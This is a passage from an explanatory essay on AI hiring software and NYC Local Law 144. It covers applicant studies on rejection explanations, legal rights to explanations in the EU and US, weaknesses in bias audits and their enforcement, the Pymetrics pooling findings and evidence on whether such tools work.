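The following experiments give some idea of how applicants respond to explanations, though none tested Stoyanovich's labels. In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) asked 921 Austrians of working age to imagine an unsuccessful application for a senior marketing job. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI or a human recruiter had conducted the interview and made the selection, and whether the rejection email gave a reason. The reason, when given, was that the leading candidates had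 at least 15 years of relevant experience and had worked in senior management and in the industry.

On a five-point scale, participants' average rating of the outcome's fairness rose from 1.86 to 2.18 when the AI's rejection included a reason, matching the rating for a human's rejection without one. Adding a reason to the human's rejection raised the rating only slightly, to 2.23. Participants' rating of how respectfully the company had treated them rose from 1.69 to 2.21 when the AI gave a reason, and from 2.06 to 2.26 when a human did.

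All these averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so the explanation made a bad experience somewhat less bad. Participants also could not check the reason they received, so a false one would presumably have pleased them just as much. This gives employers an incentive to send soothing explanations whether or not they are accurate.

Wang and colleagues measured how much job seekers value an explanation relative to other protections. In their study, 1,919 American job seekers each chose eight times between two hypothetical hiring systems whose features varied at random. A "meaningful explanation" raised the probability that a participant would choose a system by 12.8 percentage points. The option of a human evaluation from the start raised it by 12.9 points, a human review after rejection by 15.6, and an independent bias audit by only 6.8.

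That ranking supports Stoyanovich's view that informing applicants matters more than auditing, at least in terms of applicants' preferences. But participants cared more about who made the decision. Having a human decide after suggestions from an AI, rather than having the AI decide, was worth 28.7 points, about as much as cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30 to 10 percent.

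People valued an explanation about equally whether the system made few mistakes or many. If they wanted explanations only to catch errors, they should have valued them more when errors were common. Perhaps they also see an explanation as a sign of respect, though the experiment can't establish this. The experiment also presented every protection as free and didn't specify what a meaningful explanation would contain.

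Bhattacharya and Verbert came closest to testing the content of a decision label. Twenty job seekers gave a prototype their résumés and a job description, and language models returned a matching score, reasons for it and suggested improvements. Compared with their past experience of applying for jobs, participants gave the prototype median scores that were 34 percent higher for actionability, 30 percent for trust and 40 percent for fairness.

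Those figures should be discounted heavily because the participants compared a helpful new program with their memories of rejection, and the program explained its own score instead of an employer's decision. Their comments are more informative. One participant who scored 75 percent wanted to know about the other 25. Four wanted to see how they compared with people who had gotten similar jobs, which Stoyanovich's label would show. Another was advised to get a PhD, which was clear advice but no use to him because he had a family to support.

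### What applicants can demand in December 2026

European applicants have the strongest claim to an explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions and, where it allows them, generally lets people seek human intervention and contest the result. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* goes further by entitling people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right applies even when a human took part in the decision. The right covers decisions based on "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software, if those decisions significantly affect people in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

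It is less certain whether applicants can use this right yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the act and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, postponed the first three sections of Chapter III to December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems of this kind. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says that the amendment leaves dates it doesn't specifically address unchanged. If that includes the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, applicants have had a right to an explanation since the act's original general start date, August 2, 2026.

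An employer could reply that the rules defining high-risk systems are in a postponed section, so the right doesn't yet apply to anything. The employer's duty to tell people that it is using such a system is also postponed, so until December 2027 European applicants may have a right to an explanation under the act without having a right under it to be told that the system was used.

No general federal law requires American employers to give rejected applicants a reason. California will come closer to requiring one on January 1, 2027. By then, businesses already using automated tools for significant decisions, including hiring, must comply with regulations that the state's privacy agency completed in September 2025. Covered employers will have to give notice before using a tool and, on request, explain its logic and how they used its output. Applicants will also be able to opt out, with exceptions,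 including one for employers that offer an appeal to a human. The rules apply only to tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Separate California civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to hiring software and require employers to keep records for four years, but they don't give applicants a right to know why they were rejected.

The original version of Colorado's 2024 AI law came closest to the decision label. It would have required employers to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, let applicants correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators moved the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. They left the dispute for the 2026 session, so the current statute may differ from the 2024 text.

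The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act takes a different approach. An employer that plans to reject an applicant because of an outside company's background report must first give the applicant a copy and a summary of their rights, and the applicant can dispute errors. The act gives applicants the data behind a decision but not the employer's reasoning, though they receive it while a correction can still help.

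Erin Kistler and another job seeker sued the software company Eightfold in January 2026, arguing that the act also covers AI screening. According to SocialTalent's *When You Can't Explain a Rejection, You Own the Risk*, Eightfold scores candidates from 0 to 5 using résumés, LinkedIn profiles and social media. Kistler's lawyer, Rachel Dempsey, objects that applicants don't know what is in these "dossiers." If the courts accept the argument, applicants could see and correct the information behind their scores without a new law. They still wouldn't get the comparison with other candidates that Stoyanovich proposes, and the ruling wouldn't cover tools that employers build and run themselves.

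## What enforcement and later studies show

Local Law 144 didn't specify what a bias audit had to contain. It left that to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, which adopted its final rule in April 2023. Stoyanovich testified to the agency three times while it was drafting the rule, in June and November 2022 and in January 2023, the last time from an NYU classroom with about 90 of her students. She complained that vendors, employers and companies hoping to sell audits had dominated the discussion, while the job seekers the law was meant to protect had hardly taken part. She also repeated her earlier requests for uniform criteria and proof that a tool works. The final rule standardized the audit calculations but didn't require that proof.

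### What the rule requires, and of whom

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) sets out the calculations. If a tool advances or rejects people, the auditor reports the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. If a tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The rule, like the law, sets no pass mark.

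Comparing how often men and women score above the median is a poor test for bias if employers interview only the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 18 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.11. Before the rule was final, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argued in *Local Law 144* that neither the median measure nor the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft could reliably detect bias. They worked at Holistic AI, a firm that conducts such audits.

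Employers can also fall outside the law. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, a phrase that DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. An employer that bases 40 percent of its decision on a software score and 30 percent each on an interview and a work sample needs an audit, but it no longer needs one if it cuts the score to 30 percent and raises the other two to 35 percent each.

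Gibson Dunn (2023) told clients that the definition appeared to let employers use some tools without an audit, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* says employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role. The article also describes state bills that would close the gap and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors. The exemption shouldn't help an employer whose software rejects applicants before anyone has looked at them, since the employer is then relying on the software alone. But employers decide for themselves whether they are exempt, and usually nobody outside the company can check.

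### Few audits, and fewer complaints

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research by Groves and colleagues that found 19 audits published in the law's first six months. Gerchick's team, which included researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), searched for much longer and had found 44 reports from 31 organizations by early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, counting each tool and position once, and covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

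That number is a minimum, because the city keeps no public collection of audits and some employers posted a new audit at the old address, which erased the earlier one. The search took hundreds of hours, even though the law tells employers to post results "in a clear and conspicuous manner." Of the 25 reports the team found for 2023, only 13 had a successor for 2024. The law requires a new audit every year for a tool that stays in use, but some of the other employers may have stopped using theirs.

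The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 and in December 2025 called it "ineffective." According to DLA Piper, DCWP had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations. The list of companies came from researchers who had collected published audits, so it left out employers that had ignored the law completely.

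DCWP mostly waited for complaints. When the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the agency. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was advised to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, reports two real complaints in two years. The blog is a weak source, but Timko and Schmidt also describe the number of complaints as extremely low.

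DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and didn't have the resources to do much more than answer complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better routing of complaints, more help from the city's technologists and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violators nobody had complained about. This makes its reply hard to believe. An applicant who never got a notice doesn't know to complain, so the worst violations are the least likely to produce a complaint. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but the agency's own reply is enough to support this criticism.

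Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026, appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to run the agency. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists the early targets: hidden hotel fees, subscription traps, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees. Hiring software isn't among them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that by October Levine was presenting an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list any automated hiring tools they use, and noted that the agency now has more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. The city is therefore much better equipped to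 enforce Local Law 144 than it was in 2023, but it's less clear whether it will use the new capacity for this law.

### What the posted audits leave out

The audits that employers did publish contain more unfavorable results than one might expect from self-published documents. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.80 in 53 percent of them. All of the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex, and none came from comparing men with women overall. *Null Compliance*, the 2024 study of 391 employers, had found 96 percent of individual ratios above 0.80. The two figures are compatible because a single audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53 percent.

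A good ratio is harder to interpret, because 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool passes 55 percent of White applicants and 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black. The reported ratio is 0.91. Suppose another 50 applicants didn't give their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the true pass rate for Black applicants would be 50 out of 150 and the ratio 0.61. If the tool passed them all, the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. That assumes the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which they acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the rest, the share fell to 28 percent.

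Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The rule allows "test data" when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit, and 16 percent of the reports relied on it. In at least one case the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit didn't measure the hiring tool. The rule also lets a vendor pool data from many customers, so an employer can post an audit containing little or none of its own hiring data. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share results from the same analyses.

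Stoyanovich's warning about "fairwashing" fits some of these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases," but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no tool that this auditor had failed. They don't show that such claims changed any employer's buying decision, the further harm that Cahn and Enzer had predicted.

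### The Pymetrics data

Better data would fix some of these problems, but not the pooling. The best evidence on pooling comes from Pymetrics, the game-based testing company that had lobbied for the law. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), uses the company's records of about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 through December 2022, submitted by about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under their agreement with Pymetrics, the company could not edit or veto the research.

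Pymetrics has applicants play up to 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, it trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the job from those of random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anyone above 0.5 as recommended. Employers typically reject the rest without further consideration.

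With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.80, and Pymetrics' own researchers had reached the same conclusion from pooled figures. Bommasani and colleagues then analyzed each position separately, because federal guidelines call for assessing discrimination job by job. They counted a position as having adverse impact, the regulators' term for a disparate impact large enough to investigate, if the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was too large to attribute to chance.

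Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6 percent) had adverse impact against them. This share is corrected for false positives from running hundreds of tests; without the correction, it is 17.6 percent. The 82 positions were popular, drawing about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications, and 31 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, they would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications.

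An invented example shows how pooling hides this. One vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 240 of 400 (60%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Accounting | 60 of 100 (60%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | 0.60 |
| Both together | 300 of 500 (60%) | 276 of 500 (55%) | 0.92 |

The vendor can publish a ratio of 0.92 even though the ratio for Black accountants is 0.60. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example of how to calculate the ratios appears to merge all the data, across positions and even employers, so an auditor who follows it carefully would publish 0.92.

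The civil rights groups that opposed the bill in 2020 had warned about this. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model it builds, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that the seven models they inspected were constrained this way during training. Frida Polli was probably right that algorithms are easier to correct than people, but the correction didn't work for every pool of real applicants.

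These findings come from one vendor's games and may not carry over to software that reads résumés. Only about 40 percent of applicants gave their race. The data end before the city began enforcing Local Law 144, so the study tests the pooled method, not any audit filed under the law. Adverse impact isn't proof of illegal discrimination. The researchers also had no measure of how good the applicants were or whether the models picked the right ones.

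The same data are relevant to the claim in the Times article that software can make bias worse by repeating it everywhere. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, more than would be expected if each decision were independent. Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the pattern of rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. Weak applicants would also be rejected repeatedly, but when the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 Pymetrics models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52. None was therefore unsuitable for every position, though some would have had to apply very widely to get a recommendation.

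### Whether the tools work

Stoyanovich objects to more than the statistics in bias audits, because even a tool that chooses at random can do well in one. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and 200 of the 1,000 would do it well. A coin flip passes about half of each sex, for an impact ratio near 1.00, and rejects about 100 of the 200 good candidates. A second tool also passes 500 people and finds 160 of the good candidates, but it passes 270 men and 230 women, for a ratio of 0.85. Anyone choosing between them on the published audits would pick the coin flip because its ratio is closer to 1.00.

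In June 2022 she therefore asked DCWP to require that audits cover this too, and that they include the criteria and method behind any claim that a tool works. In January 2023 she added that the notices to applicants could help expose tools that don't work, because people would see what they were being judged on. Employers also had a reason to care, since the software they were paying for was making them lose good candidates.

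Her evidence was an audit she published with colleagues in 2022, with Rhea as first author. It examined Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer a job seeker's personality from a résumé or an online profile. The team included data scientists, a sociologist, an industrial psychologist and an investigative journalist. They tested the vendors' own assumption that a person's personality stays the same when irrelevant details change, by giving the software the same person's information in different forms. They didn't argue about whether personality predicts job performance.

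They checked whether people kept roughly the same rank on each trait from one version to the next, and whether everyone's scores shifted up or down together. Both products failed on important comparisons. Crystal frequently gave a different personality for the same résumé in PDF and plain text. Humantic AI gave different results for a person's résumé and LinkedIn profile, and it persistently linked applicants to other data about them, often incorrectly. The team concluded that neither product could count as a valid test.

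The PDF result is the more damaging one. A vendor could defend some difference between scores from a LinkedIn profile and a résumé, because they contain different information, but changing the file format doesn't change the applicant's character. A score that changes for reasons unrelated to the applicant can't reliably predict how that person will work. Stability alone doesn't make a score useful, though. A score based on the number of letters in a surname would be stable but useless. The audit didn't measure job performance or discrimination, and it covered only two products as they were in 2022, so it doesn't show how many hiring tools were this bad then or are now.

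It also had no comparison with human recruiters, who might themselves rate a person differently after seeing a badly formatted résumé. The best evidence comparing AI with human recruiters is a field experiment by Brian Jabarian of Chicago Booth and Luca Henkel, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025). A recruitment company randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters made the hiring decision in every case, using the interview and a standardized test.

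The AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, a rise from about 8.7 to 9.7 percent of applicants. They also led to 18 percent more people starting work and 17 percent more still in the job after 30 days, so people hired after AI interviews were about as likely as the others to stay that long. The AI also drew out more information relevant to the decision. Of the applicants who had a choice, 78 percent picked the AI. Reports of gender discrimination in a follow-up survey fell by nearly half, but these reflect how applicants felt about the interview, whereas a bias audit measures selection rates.

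This is much stronger evidence than an abandoned Amazon program or a vendor's promises, and it counts against the assumption that using AI in hiring must leave applicants worse off. But the AI only asked the questions. It didn't score anyone or recommend a rejection, so Local Law 144 might not cover it, and the result is weak evidence about the software that worried Stoyanovich.

Employers could run a similar test on their screening tools by advancing a small random sample of the applicants the software marked for rejection, hiding the scores from the interviewers, and tracking how many were hired and did well. Over a few hundred applicants, this would show whether the tool does better than chance. Local Law 144 doesn't require such a test, though it would answer Stoyanovich's question more directly than any impact ratio.
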